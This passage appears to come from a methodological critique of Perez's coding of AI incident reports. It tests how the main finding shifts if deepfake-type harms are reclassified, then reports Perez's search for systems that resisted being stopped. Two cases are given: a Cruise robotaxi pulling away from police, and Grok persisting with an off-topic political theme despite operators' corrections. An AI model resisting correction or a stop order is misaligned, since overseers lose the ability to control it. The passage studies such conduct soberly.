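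The main finding depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classed harmful AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a failure of legal authority, although he accepts that platforms cannot reliably screen it out beforehand. Informational harms account for 236 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 236 were reclassified as failures of technology, the totals would become 270 for authority and 362 for technology, and the finding would reverse. That assumption is extreme because some of the 236 cases do not involve such content, but some cases classed as economic and societal harms do. The finding for agentic systems depends much less on this rule, because only five of their cases fell under missing authority.

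Perez also looked for systems that resisted being stopped, the danger that motivates much of the theory about off switches, and found two cases in 1,213. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting the same political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is much like an agent that disables its own off switch. Such resistance was rare in public reports up to May 2026, but few of the systems in those reports were capable of it.
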